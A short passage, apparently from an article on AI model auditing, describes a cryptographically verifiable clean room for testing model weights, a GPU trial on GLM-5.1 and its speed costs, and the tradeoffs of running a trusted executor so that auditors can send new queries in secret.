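McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a different arrangement, which they call a verifiable clean room. Their company, Tinfoil, sells the software for it. The auditor supplies the test data and code, the laboratory supplies the weights, and the hardware gives both sides cryptographic evidence of what ran. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, tried this with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. The protection reduced speed by 33% to 38% when the auditor's software was collecting activations. Most of the slowdown came from turning off the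 GPU recordings, so a graph that included the measurements might avoid much of it.

In the clean room, both sides must agree on the code before it runs. That suits a final test that an auditor wants to repeat exactly, but it is awkward for an investigation in which each question depends on the previous result. A laboratory could run the trusted executor inside the clean room's protected hardware. The two sides would agree on the executor once, and the auditor could then send new graphs without further approval. To keep the auditor's questions secret, the hardware would also have to stop the laboratory's staff from reading the executor's copies of those graphs, which would make it harder for the staff to investigate a suspected attack.
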